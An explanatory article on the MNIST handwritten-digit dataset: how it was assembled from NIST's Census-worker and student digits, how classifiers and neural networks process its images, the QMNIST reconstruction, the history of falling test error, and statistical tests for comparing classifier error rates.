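# MNIST: handwritten digits as a benchmark and as a stimulus for probing neural networks

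## What MNIST is, how it was made and how a network reads a digit

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, each labeled from 0 to 9. The name is short for "Modified NIST". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the handwriting, and three researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges, rearranged and reprocessed it. They finished the set by 1994 and released it in 1998. It became a standard test in machine learning, which builds programs by fitting them to examples. In *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) counted more than 30,000 citations after two decades and found that researchers were still actively using the data.

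Some researchers fit a program to part of MNIST and score it by counting its mistakes on the rest. Others show the digits to a neural network to study the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A single image is enough to explain the few concepts that both uses rely on.

### One image, 784 numbers

MNIST stores an image of a handwritten 3 as a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns. Each cell, or pixel, holds a whole number from 0 (blank paper) to 255 (full ink). The values in between are greys, which occur mostly along the edges of strokes. Read row by row, the grid is a list of 784 numbers. The only other information the dataset holds about the image is its label, "3".

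The digit fits inside a box of 20 by 20 pixels, so at least 384 of the 784 values are zero in every image. The images have no colour and no second object, and the digit is always near the middle. LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the set from a web page, *The MNIST Database*, where they recommended it to people who wanted to try learning methods on real data "while spending minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". The four compressed files total less than 12 megabytes.

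### A linear classifier

A classifier is any procedure that takes the 784 numbers and returns one of the ten labels. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, an early comparison of methods on MNIST, started from the linear classifier, "possibly the simplest classifier that one might consider". It computes one score for each of the ten digits. For the digit 3, it multiplies every pixel value by a number specific to that pixel and that digit, adds up the 784 products and then adds one more constant:

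score for 3 = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. Each of the other nine scores uses the same pixels with its own weights and bias, and the classifier returns the digit with the highest score. The classifier has 7,840 weights (784 for each digit) and ten biases, for a total of 7,850 adjustable values, or parameters.

The weights for one digit form a 28 by 28 picture. Ink on a pixel raises that digit's score if the pixel's weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Most people leave the middle of a 0 empty, so sensible weights for 0 are negative there. Ink in the centre then counts against a 0 and in favour of a digit such as 1.

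These raw scores are called logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, so most modern classifiers convert them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose the logit for 3 is 5, the logit for 8 is 3, and the other eight logits are 0. Softmax then gives the 3 a probability of 0.84, the 8 a probability of 0.11, and each of the rest about 0.006.

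The weights are learned from the training set of 60,000 MNIST images. A training program runs an image through the classifier, compares the output with the label, and measures the mismatch with a number called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. In the example above, it is 0.17 if the label is 3 and 2.17 if the label is 8. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a procedure called gradient descent. In a linear classifier, the weight between a pixel and a digit changes in proportion to the pixel's value times the gap between the target (1 for the correct digit, 0 for the others) and the current probability. A blank pixel therefore causes no change, and an image that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence causes almost no change.

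The other 10,000 images are the test set. They must be kept out of training, because a classifier with enough parameters can memorise its training images and still fail on new ones. Test error is the share of test images that the classifier labels wrongly, so one percentage point is 100 images. Accuracy is 100% minus test error. The linear classifier on plain pixels has a test error of 12% on the list that LeCun and colleagues kept, whereas random guessing would give about 90%.

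### A hidden layer

A linear classifier has only one set of weights per digit, but people write the same digit in different ways. A 7 may or may not have a bar through its stem, and the same weights have to work for both. A neural network avoids this limitation by adding at least one hidden layer between the pixels and the logits.

A network might have 300 units in that extra step. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the 784 pixels, adds its own bias, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice today replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged; networks of the 1990s mostly used a smooth S-shaped curve. The function's output is the unit's activation. Ten output units then compute the logits as before, but from the 300 activations instead of the 784 pixels.

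A layer is a group of units that process the same input in parallel. The 300 units here form a hidden layer, since their values are neither the network's input nor its output. The list of 300 activations it produces for an image is the layer's representation of that image. The hidden layer has 784 × 300 weights and 300 biases, or 235,500 parameters. The output layer adds 300 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 3,010 parameters, for a total of 238,510.

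Without the non-linear function in the middle, the hidden layer would add nothing, because the network would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which a single set of 7,850 parameters could reproduce exactly. The function lets one unit respond to the bar of a crossed seven and another to the bare stem, and the output layer can give both a positive weight for the digit 7.

One such network at Bell Laboratories took 20 by 20 images and had 300 hidden units and about 123,300 weights. It learned from only 60,000 examples, so by the usual reckoning it had far more weights than the data could determine. LeCun and colleagues called its low test error "somewhat of a mystery". They conjectured that training always passes through a phase in which the weights are small. Each unit then works in the nearly straight part of its S-shaped curve, so the whole network behaves much like a linear classifier,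 and its effective complexity grows only as the weights do.

Many networks used on MNIST are convolutional. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions share one set of weights, so the layer applies the same detector (for a short diagonal stroke, say) across the image. The output of one detector is a feature map, a small image that records where the detector responded. Later layers combine feature maps at a coarser resolution, so a slight shift of the digit matters less. Sharing weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. LeNet 1, an early convolutional network from the Bell Laboratories group, needed about 100,000 multiply-and-add steps per image but had only about 3,000 free parameters, fewer than half as many as the linear classifier above.

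### A score, or a look inside

A benchmark is a fixed dataset and a fixed score for comparing methods. As a benchmark, MNIST measures how many of the 10,000 test images a classifier gets wrong, regardless of how it reaches its answers. A nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar training images and copies their labels, is scored the same way as a neural network.

A probe stimulus is an input that researchers give a network to study its internal response, regardless of its accuracy. With digits, they can test whether all the 3s produce similar activations, or whether some unit responds only to closed loops. The network may have been trained to label digits, or it may have been trained on photographs and never shown a labelled digit. Digits are suitable probe stimuli for the same reasons they are easy to classify. The images are small, the categories are few and uncontroversial,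 and little else in the picture can confuse the result.

This second kind of work often uses two tools. The first is a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes a frozen layer's activations as input instead of pixels. For the 300-unit layer above, the probe has 3,010 parameters. If it labels new images accurately, weighted sums of the layer's activations are enough to identify the digit. A linear classifier gets 88% right from the pixels alone, so a probe on MNIST has to beat this raw-pixel baseline before we can learn anything about the network from its accuracy.

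The other tool is the direction: a fixed vector in activation space (for this layer, a list of 300 numbers) along which some property changes. The output layer supplies an example. Write *h* for the 300 activations, and **w**₃ and **w**₂ for the output weights of the digits 3 and 2. The difference between the two logits is then

logit for 3 − logit for 2 = (**w**₃ − **w**₂) · *h* + (b₃ − b₂)

where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The vector **w**₃ − **w**₂ is a direction from "2" towards "3". Push the activations along it and the network's output shifts towards 3 at the expense of 2; push them at right angles to it and the balance between those two digits does not move.

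### Census workers and high school students

A network's score and its representation of a digit both depend on the digits in its training set. MNIST's digits came from a particular group of people and were collected in a particular way.

Researchers had long complained that there was no large public set of characters. In the early 1960s Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed copies of his own collection of handwritten characters to other laboratories, probably fewer than twenty in all. Hardt and Recht recount that John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart at the Stanford Research Institute tested machines and people on it, and that the people misread 15.7% of the characters. The researchers concluded that useful images needed at least 20 by 20 pixels, ideally about 30 by 30, and that a data set needed hundreds or even thousands of samples of each character. MNIST, made some thirty years later,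 has about 6,000 training images of each digit, each 28 by 28 pixels.

The Bell Laboratories group had tried two other sets before MNIST. Their own collection held 1,200 digits from 12 writers, whom LeCun and colleagues describe as "cooperative friends of the researchers", and recognisers soon got more than 99% of its test digits right. A set of digits from handwritten postal codes was more realistic, but the software that cut the codes into single digits mangled about 2% of the test images, so a fragment labelled 7 might look like a 1. The test set had only 2,007 digits, so an error rate of 3% meant about 60 mistakes, too few for a reliable comparison. The Postal Service also asked the group not to pass the data on.

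NIST's collection grew out of work for the US Census Bureau, which in the late 1980s asked NIST to help it evaluate commercial claims that machines could read handwriting. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist et al., 1992) describes an open test that the two agencies held in 1992. Each participant received a disc of labelled characters for training and, later, a disc of unlabelled ones to classify. Twenty-six organisations returned results. The training characters came from forms that 2,100 of the Census Bureau's 3,400 permanent field workers filled in and sent back. The test characters came from 500 high school students, who filled in similar forms as a short exercise in mathematics and science classes.

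Participants who had reached error rates below 1% on held-out Census digits did much worse on the students' digits; about half of the systems got more than 5% of them wrong. NIST then measured the gap with a single nearest-neighbour method, training on 450 writers from one group and testing on 50 writers at a time from either:

| Source of training digits | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
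|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

In the table, a classifier trained on the students' digits did about equally well on both groups, while one trained on the Census workers' digits made four times as many errors on the students' digits as on those of other Census workers. The students' digits were more varied than the Census workers'.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer several explanations. The field workers who chose to return a form to their employer were probably more careful than students who had to fill one in during class. NIST also used different software to cut out the characters for the two sets, and the program for the Census forms failed much more often, which may have filtered out the hardest cases. Students also crossed their sevens far more often. When Kodak, one of the participants, added crossed sevens to its training data and changed nothing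 else, its digit error fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. The students' digits were hard for people too. A person who labelled 10,000 of them at about two per second got 1.57% wrong.

NIST's division is a fair and useful test of how a system will cope with unfamiliar handwriting, but the Bell Laboratories group had a different purpose. Their methods chose how complex a classifier should be by matching its capacity, roughly its number of free parameters, to the amount and difficulty of the training data. The theory behind this assumes that training and test examples come from the same source, and that assumption did not hold for NIST's division. LeCun and colleagues granted that such a mismatch can occur in real applications but thought it prudent, and usually possible, to guard against it. *EMNIST* (2017), which extended the MNIST format to letters, similarly says that testing on the students has merit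 as the harder task, but that the two groups may be too dissimilar for the result to mean much.

MNIST's creators therefore mixed the two groups. As a result, an MNIST score measures performance on new writers from the same two groups of Americans who supplied the training digits. By design, it does not measure performance on handwriting from a different population, as a score on NIST's original division would have.

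### Mixing, scaling and centring

The students' digits were in scrambled order, but NIST had supplied a writer number for each, so the group could sort them by writer. It put the digits from the first 250 students in the training set and those from the other 250 in the test set, giving each set nearly 30,000 images. It then filled each set up to 60,000 with census workers' digits, taking them from the start of NIST's sequence for the training set and from number 35,000 onwards for the test set. No writer appears in both sets, so a classifier cannot score better on the test set by having learned a particular person's handwriting.

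The group then distributed only 10,000 of the 60,000 test images, about half from students and half from Census workers, and nobody kept the other 50,000. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, guess that handling the full set was annoyingly slow on the computers of the time. That is plausible, since LeCun and colleagues thought it worth mentioning that one of their methods had to keep 24 megabytes of training images in memory.

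NIST's originals were 128 by 128 pixels, each either black or white. To make an MNIST image, a program cropped the digit and scaled it to fit a 20 by 20 box without changing its proportions. Rescaling produced the greys. If a digit 50 pixels tall shrinks to 20, each new pixel covers a 2.5 by 2.5 patch of old ones, and a patch that is half ink becomes mid-grey. The program then placed the digit in a 28 by 28 image with its centre of mass in the middle. The centre of mass is the average row and column of the pixels, weighted by their grey values.

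MNIST centres each digit by its centre of mass, but Burges and Cortes had at first centred digits by bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains the digit. LeCun and colleagues note on the MNIST page that methods which compare whole images, such as nearest neighbours, make fewer errors with bounding-box centring. Centring by mass places a 6 higher in the image than centring by bounding box does, because most of its ink is in the loop at the bottom. Some early experiments also straightened slanted digits first.

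### Rebuilding the lost steps

The published description leaves out how the program cropped the originals, whether it ignored stray specks, how it computed the greys, and how it rounded the centre of mass to a whole pixel. The code was lost, along with any record of who wrote each digit. Léon Bottou joined the Bell Laboratories project in the summer of 1994, after the dataset was finished. Twenty-five years later, he and Chhavi Yadav set out to recover the procedure by reproducing its output.

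To reconstruct MNIST, Yadav and Bottou started from the written description of how it was made and from an old routine that survived in the source code of Lush, a programming language that Bottou and LeCun had developed. The routine computes grey levels from the exact overlap between old and new pixels, whereas standard methods interpolate between neighbouring values. The reconstructed images looked right, and networks trained on them behaved as they do on MNIST, but Yadav and Bottou could not match each image to its original because thousands of 1s, for example, look nearly alike.

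Yadav and Bottou started from the anti-aliasing, the pattern of greys along a stroke's edge. This pattern depends on exactly where the old pixel grid fell on the new one, so it works almost like a fingerprint. They noticed that the lightest 0 in their reconstruction matched the lightest 0 in MNIST, and they adjusted their centring and rescaling code until the greys of that pair and a few others agreed. They could then measure how closely two images matched by taking the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences, allowing the reconstruction to shift slightly before comparing.

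Given a distance for any pair of images, matching the two training sets is an assignment problem, which means pairing each of the 60,000 MNIST images with a different one of the 60,000 reconstructions so that the sum of the distances is as small as possible. The Hungarian algorithm solves this exactly. If each MNIST digit were instead paired with its nearest reconstruction, two similar 1s could be paired with the same reconstruction, leaving the true partner of one of them unused.

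Yadav and Bottou used the worst pairs in the optimal matching to find errors in their code, corrected them and matched again. They repeated this through several versions, using only training images. The final reconstruction is not an exact copy. In a typical image, about 76 of the 784 pixels differ from the original, none by more than one grey level out of 255. In 147 of the 60,000 training images, about 0.25%, the whole digit is shifted by one pixel, because the computed centre of mass was so close to the border between two pixels that a tiny error moved it across. The test error of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, varies by at most 0.02 percentage points depending on whether its training and test images come from MNIST or the reconstruction.

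The reconstruction is called QMNIST. Because Yadav and Bottou had the procedure for making the whole test set, they could also apply it to the 50,000 test digits that nobody had distributed. This gave them a large new test set from the same source, on which classifiers do slightly worse than on the 10,000 in MNIST.

### What turned up

Some of the findings correct the published record. LeCun and colleagues gave the number of student digits as 58,527, but NIST's files contain 58,646. Following the recipe exactly produced one 0 too many and one 8 too few. The extra 0 was a duplicate that the makers of MNIST had removed, and it was the only duplicate in the parts of NIST's collection that they used.

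The MNIST page also gives the wrong order for the test images. It lists the clean Census digits as the first 5,000 and the harder student digits as the last 5,000, but Yadav and Bottou traced each image to its source and found 5,001 student digits followed by 4,999 Census digits. Anyone who tested on only the first half because it was supposed to be easier had used the harder images.

Those 4,999 Census digits are consecutive images from NIST's sequence, and only 48 people wrote them, a small sample for half of the field's most popular test set. Yadav and Bottou consider this a minor problem because the digits are so clean that they add little to any classifier's test error. Their argument is sound, but it also means that most of the mistakes that separate one good classifier from another fall on the other 5,001 images, which at most 250 teenagers wrote. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit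 Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), which builds new tests from QMNIST's writer records, lists 539 writers for the training set and 535 for the test set. The test figure must refer to all 60,000 test digits, since at most 298 people wrote the 10,000 in common use. The training figure is more than double the "approximately 250" on the MNIST page, which seems to count only the students.

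Most of the MNIST training file alternates between digits written by students and digits written by Census workers. The student digits are in random order, but the Census digits keep NIST's original order, grouped by writer. Training programs usually process images in small batches, so if the images are taken in file order, half of a batch will often come from a single Census worker. Yadav and Bottou recommend shuffling the file before training.

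A rounding mistake in MNIST leaves the digits' centre of mass, on average, half a pixel away from the true centre of the image. A program that moves a digit by whole pixels cannot centre it exactly, but the errors, of up to half a pixel in either direction, should cancel over thousands of images. A network trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set.

Yadav and Bottou report the effect without giving a cause, but a likely one is that the network's weights belong to fixed pixel positions. The test images went through the same faulty code as the training images, so they have the same offset, and the weights fit digits in that position. If only one set is corrected, every test digit is half a pixel out of place. That is enough to change the values along every stroke. Where a fully inked pixel borders a blank one, a half-pixel shift turns the sharp edge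 into a mid-grey. Anyone who wants to run new handwriting through a network trained on MNIST should therefore reproduce the error.

Other traces of the old code are harmless. The dark parts of thick strokes have a faint periodic ripple, which Yadav and Bottou traced to a factor of 0.99 still visible in the Lush source code. From the spacing of the ripple, they worked out that the program had doubled the resolution of small originals before shrinking them. They could think of no reasonably simple procedure that would explain why MNIST has noticeably more pixels with the value 128, and fewer with the value 255, than their reconstruction.

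Mixing the two groups of writers did not make the training and test sets quite alike. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting differences between datasets, reports a measurable difference between them, and many of the most unusual images were 6s. On average, the training 6s lean slightly to the right, and the test 6s are more open and better centred. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, against a threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels). But it is hard to see by eye, and the study's check for damaging shifts rated it harmless. One possible cause is that only 48 people wrote about half of the test 6s, so a few of them with an unusually round loop could move the average.

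## How error rates fell after 1994

The lowest published test error on MNIST fell from 0.7% in 1995 to about 0.1% in 2020, or from about 70 misread digits in 10,000 to about 10. Researchers achieved this mostly by designing or training their classifiers, in various ways, to ignore changes to an image that don't change which digit it shows. A 7 is still a 7 if the writer slants it, shifts it or presses harder. Researchers no longer compete for the lowest error on MNIST, so the figures below are a historical record.

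### The Bell Laboratories comparisons

The group that made MNIST was also the first to compare methods on it. Bottou, Cortes and colleagues presented *Comparison of classifier methods* at a conference in Jerusalem in October 1994. In 1995 the same eleven researchers published the figures in the middle column of the table. LeCun also kept an informal leaderboard on his web page, which Hardt and Recht reproduce as it stood on February 2, 1999. The right-hand column gives the leaderboard's main entries; the other entries have error rates from 0.85% to 7.6%.

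| Method | LeCun and colleagues, 1995 | Leaderboard, February 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, plain pixels | – | 12.0% |
| Linear classifier, straightened digits | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, plain pixels | – | 5.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, straightened digits | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Nearest neighbours, tangent distance | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| One hidden layer of 300 units, plain pixels | – | 4.7% |
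| One hidden layer of 300 units, straightened digits | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Support vector machine, distorted copies | – | 0.8% |
| LeNet-1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5, no distorted copies | – | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, distorted copies | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks, boosted | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Straightening a digit means shearing it until its main axis is vertical. This step cut the error of the hidden-layer network by two thirds and that of nearest neighbours by half. Neither method can otherwise correct for slant.

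Nearest neighbours compares two images pixel by pixel, so two identical 3s can look far apart if one sits slightly to the left. Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1992), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, changed the way of measuring distance. If a program gradually rotates an image P, its pixel values trace a curve through the space of all possible images, and close to P a straight line approximates that curve. Simard and his coauthors did this for seven transformations: horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, scaling, two kinds of squeezing and shearing, and line thickness. Together the seven lines span a flat surface:

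P′ = P + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + … + a₇t₇

Each t is a tangent vector, the change in pixel values per unit of one transformation, and each a is the amount of that transformation applied. The tangent distance between two images is the shortest distance between their surfaces, which a program can find exactly by solving a small system of linear equations. The flat surface matches true rotation only for small angles, which helps with digits because a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9.

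Support vector machines address a weakness of the linear classifier, which adds up pixels one at a time and so cannot express "ink here and also there". Products of pixels can express it, but a 784-pixel image has about 16 billion products of four pixels, so the support vector machine avoids computing them. Training finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes, which depends only on the training examples nearest to it, called support vectors. To classify a new image, the machine takes its dot product with each support vector, raises each result to the fourth power and adds them up with learned weights. This shortcut, called a kernel, gives the same answer as a linear classifier working on all 16 billion products.

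LeCun and colleagues found the support vector machine's accuracy "most remarkable" because the method used no knowledge of the geometry of images. However, it had to store about 25,000 support vectors and took about two seconds to classify each digit on a Sun workstation, compared with 0.04 seconds for LeNet-5. LeNet-5 took longer to train, needing 20 days to the support vector machine's 10.

### Why convolution suits digits

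A support vector machine would do just as well if someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order, and so would a network whose hidden units each take input from every pixel. Neither has built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network such as LeNet-5 has that information built into its architecture.

LeNet-5 takes a 32 by 32 pixel image of the digit. Each unit in its first layer multiplies the values in a 5 by 5 patch of pixels by 25 weights and adds a bias. The layer applies the same 26 parameters, which make up a filter, at every position where the patch fits, 28 across and 28 down, and the outputs form a feature map of 28 by 28 units. The layer has six such filters, which produce six feature maps and use 156 parameters in total. If each of its 4,704 units had its own weight for every pixel, the layer would need 4.8 million weights.

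The saving works because a corner or the end of a stroke looks much the same wherever it occurs. A filter that detects corners therefore learns from every corner in every training image. A fully connected network would have to learn a separate detector for each position, and would need examples of corners in each one.

LeNet-5 then pools each feature map down to 14 by 14 by averaging each block of 2 by 2 units, multiplying the result by a learned coefficient and adding a bias. Later networks mostly keep the largest of the four values instead. Both methods lose some precision about where a feature was, which is useful for digits because the rough arrangement of features identifies the digit, while their exact positions vary from writer to writer. A 7, for example, has a stroke end at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke end near the bottom. If the whole digit moves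 by two pixels, its features move by only one unit in the pooled map.

LeNet-5 then repeats the convolution and pooling. Sixteen new filters combine the pooled maps, and each of their units responds to a 14 by 14 pixel region of the original image, large enough to hold a loop or a junction. After the second round of pooling, the maps measure 5 by 5. Layers of 120 and 84 units combine them, and ten output units classify the digit. The network has about 60,000 parameters, most of them in its last layers.

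### Postal digits

The Bell Laboratories group had developed LeNet-1 on digits from US Postal Service envelopes, and that set, USPS, long remained in use alongside MNIST. The common version has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, each 16 by 16 pixels. The USPS digits are harder than MNIST's, partly because some are badly cut. Simard and colleagues measured USPS error rates of 5.9% for plain nearest neighbours, 3.3% for the group's best neural network and 2.6% for tangent distance. Tangent distance had less than half that error rate on MNIST, though it also had about six times as many training examples there. They remarked that procedures with less than 0.5% error on other digit sets barely got below 4% on USPS.

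NIST's original test on digits written by high school students was also harder than MNIST. Tangent distance came first among the 25 participants who trained on NIST's data, but the overall winner trained on a much larger private collection.

### When kernel methods led

Hardt and Recht recall that MNIST became a showcase for kernel methods in the early 2000s, and that these methods held the top result for a while. The record came from the virtual support vector machine, which trains once, makes slightly shifted copies of its support vectors and trains again on the enlarged set. On the 1999 leaderboard its error rate was 0.8%, just behind the boosted networks. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, listed it at 0.6%, ahead of the boosted networks by 0.1 percentage points, or ten test images.

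Support vector machines' lead over neural networks was much smaller than the shift in fashion towards them. Simard and his coauthors, then at Microsoft Research, reported a pattern that the organisers of the main neural network conference had noticed in its submissions in 2000. Papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and papers with "support vector machines" were more likely. Simard's group blamed a perception that training a network took "arcane black magic". The virtual support vector machine's record is weak evidence for kernels themselves, since the plain version had stayed at 1.1% and the improvement came with the shifted copies.

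### Distorted copies of the training digits

The Bell Laboratories group had already trained LeNet-5 on distorted copies of the training digits. They added 540,000 shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared versions to the 60,000 originals, and the test error fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. These distortions are all affine, so they keep straight lines straight.

Simard, Steinkraus and Platt attributed some of the variation in handwriting to uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, damped by inertia, and imitated it with what they called elastic distortions. Their program gives every pixel a random horizontal and vertical displacement, blurs the displacements so that nearby pixels move together, and multiplies them by a constant that sets the strength of the distortion. Too little blurring turns the digit into noise, while a great deal of it shifts the whole digit without changing its shape.

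A displacement rarely lands exactly on a pixel, so the program interpolates. Suppose the displacement moves a pixel to a point three quarters of the way from one column to the next and halfway between two rows. If the two pixels in the upper row are 3 and 7, interpolating between them gives 6. If those in the lower row are 5 and 9, it gives 8. The new grey value is halfway between 6 and 8, which is 7.

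Simard and colleagues then trained two networks, a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units and a small convolutional network. They used 50,000 of the training images for learning and the remaining 10,000 for choosing settings, so they did not tune on the test set.

| Training images | 800 hidden units | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1.6% | – |
| With affine distortions | 1.1% | 0.6% |
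| With elastic distortions | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Distorted copies cut the plain network's error by more than half, and convolution then took off another 0.3 points. The resulting 0.4% was the best result reported at the time. The top left figure was also an improvement on the 1999 leaderboard, where a similar network with 1,000 hidden units had an error of 4.5%. Simard and colleagues attributed such improvements to computers that were about thirty times faster, which allowed hundreds of passes through the data, and to a loss function that sped up training.

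Faster hardware soon lowered the error rate of plain networks, which have no convolution. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and his colleagues reached 0.35%. Their best network had five hidden layers and about 12 million weights, 200 times as many as LeNet-5. They trained it on a graphics card, which is made for video games but also speeds up neural networks, and applied new distortions to the entire training set before each pass. Without the distortions, a network of that size would have overfitted.

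### Committees of networks

A committee combines the outputs of several classifiers, which helps when their mistakes differ. The boosted LeNet-4 networks of the 1990s were an early example. The first network trained normally. The second trained on a set of digits of which the first had classified half correctly and half incorrectly, and the third trained on digits about which the first two disagreed. Adding the three networks' scores gave an error rate of 0.7%.

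Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, looked for a simpler way to make the networks' mistakes differ. They first trained seven networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. These had error rates between 1.72% and 1.91%, and averaging their outputs gave 1.70%, barely better than the best single network. They then rescaled the digits to a different width for each of six networks and trained the seventh on the originals. That committee's error rate was 1.31%, lower than that of any of its members. The same method with the large five-layer networks lowered the record to 0.31%.

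The following year, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber did the same with convolutional networks in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). They trained five networks on each of the seven versions of the data, which took about 14 hours per network. The 35 networks averaged 0.44% error, and the committee had 0.23%. To check whether the extra versions of the data were responsible, they trained a single network on all seven. It had 0.52% error, so the gain came from averaging. For 20 of the 23 digits the committee misread, its second choice was correct.

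The same design, a committee of 35 networks, had an error rate of 0.77% on about 58,000 digits from NIST's broader handwriting collection, more than three times its error rate on MNIST.

### How often people misread digits

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber wrote that their 0.23% error rate was the first from an artificial method to come close to people's error rate on MNIST, about 0.2%. The human figure comes from LeCun and colleagues, who in 1995 compared their classifiers with "our estimate of human performance, 0.2%" and did not say how they arrived at it.

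Two better-documented measurements of human error come from other sets. For their work on tangent distance in 1992, Simard and colleagues had two members of the group label the USPS test set by hand, and their error was 2.5%, or about 50 digits. The two people also disagreed with each other on 2.5% of the digits, which suggests that many of these digits had no clear answer. The person who quickly labelled the students' digits for NIST had an error of 1.57%.

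Half of MNIST's test images come from those same students. At an error rate of 1.57%, a person would misread about 79 of them, for a total error of 0.8% even with no mistakes on the Census workers' half. LeNet-5 had the same error rate in 1999. A careful reader with no time limit would surely do better, and 0.2% may be right for such a reader, but that figure is weak evidence for claims that a machine has matched or overtaken people on MNIST.

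### Below 0.2%

After 2012, each improvement amounted to only a few test images. A vote among five networks brought the error to 0.21%. *APAC* (2015) reached 0.23% with a single convolutional network and 0.26% with a single network without convolution. It distorted the digits at test time as well as in training, and combined the network's predictions for many distorted copies of each test digit. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists later committees of networks at 0.19%, 0.17% and 0.13%, and reports 0.10% for its own combination.

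The lowest of these error rates need care, because anyone who scores enough committees on the test set will find one that does well by chance. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (2020) reports a lowest error of 0.09% (99.91% accuracy), but this was the best of 1,000 committees drawn from 30 networks of each of three designs. Its strongest kind of committee averaged 0.135%. The 0.13% listed in *MNIST-NET10* is also an average. About 0.13% is therefore the lowest error rate that readers can trust to reflect a method rather than luck. That is 13 images, few enough that wrong labels in the test set begin to matter.

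In 2021, Hardt and Recht wrote that a wide range of convolutional networks gets below 0.5% error without difficulty, and that researchers widely consider MNIST "too easy" for current work. An accuracy of 99.5% is now a sign that a new method or piece of code can learn, but it doesn't show that one strong method is better than another. Some researchers have moved to harder images in the same format, such as the clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and the multi-digit challenges of 2025 test whether models can read whole numbers.

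## What a small difference in test error can show

The best results on MNIST differ by a few images. Of the 10,000 test digits, a committee with an error of 0.13% misreads 13, and one with 0.17% misreads 17. The test digits are a sample of what the same people could have written, and another sample would have given both committees slightly different scores.

### The margin around one error rate

Suppose a classifier would misread a share p of an unlimited supply of digits from MNIST's source. Each test image then works like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "misread" with probability p. Over n independent tosses, the observed error rate ν scatters around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Nobody knows p, so the usual method puts ν in its place and reports

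ν ± z√(ν(1−ν)/n)

The constant z sets the confidence level. With many images the scatter follows a bell curve, and about 95% of such a curve lies within two standard deviations of its centre, so z is about 2 for 95% confidence.

For an error of 1% on 10,000 images, ν(1−ν)/n is 0.00000099, and its square root is about 0.1%. Doubling that gives a margin of 0.2%, so the result is 1% ± 0.2%, or 100 ± 20 mistakes. The committee with 13 mistakes has a margin of about 7 either way, so it cannot be distinguished from the one with 17 this way. On the 1999 leaderboard, LeNet-5 made about 80 mistakes and the plain support vector machine about 110, but even this much larger difference is doubtful because their intervals (62 to 98 and 89 to 131) overlap.

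Yadav and Bottou use this formula but warn that it holds only for a single use of the test set. It also assumes that the images are independent, which is not quite true. If one of the 48 Census workers who wrote half the test digits wrote 7s oddly, a classifier might misclassify all of that person's 7s. The uncertainty about the error rate on new writers is therefore somewhat larger than the formula gives.

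### Counting only the disagreements

Two classifiers tested on the same images share much of their luck, because a badly written 4 is hard for both. A paired test removes the shared part by ignoring every image on which the two are both right or both wrong. Write n₁₂ for the number of images that only the first classifier misreads, and n₂₁ for the number that only the second misreads. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be a fair coin toss, and the difference n₁₂ − n₂₁ would have a standard deviation of √(n₁₂ + n₂₁). The first classifier is worse, with 95% confidence, if

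n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

The constant is 1.7 and not 2 because the test looks for a difference in one direction only.

In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes on the 10,000 images and another makes 170.

| | Second classifier right | Second classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier right | 9,790 | 10 |
| First classifier wrong | 40 | 160 |

Taken separately, the two error counts are 200 ± 28 and 170 ± 26, and these ranges overlap. The paired test uses only the 40 images that the first classifier alone got wrong and the 10 that the second alone got wrong. The difference of 30 exceeds the test's threshold of 1.7 × √50, or about 12, and is 4.2 standard deviations from zero.

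The error totals alone are not enough to judge such a difference. Two very different classifiers could also make 200 and 170 mistakes while disagreeing on 230 images, with 130 misread only by the first and 100 only by the second. The difference is still 30, but it is now only 2.0 standard deviations, which is much weaker evidence. Comparing two methods on MNIST therefore requires a list of the images each one misread, which papers seldom print.

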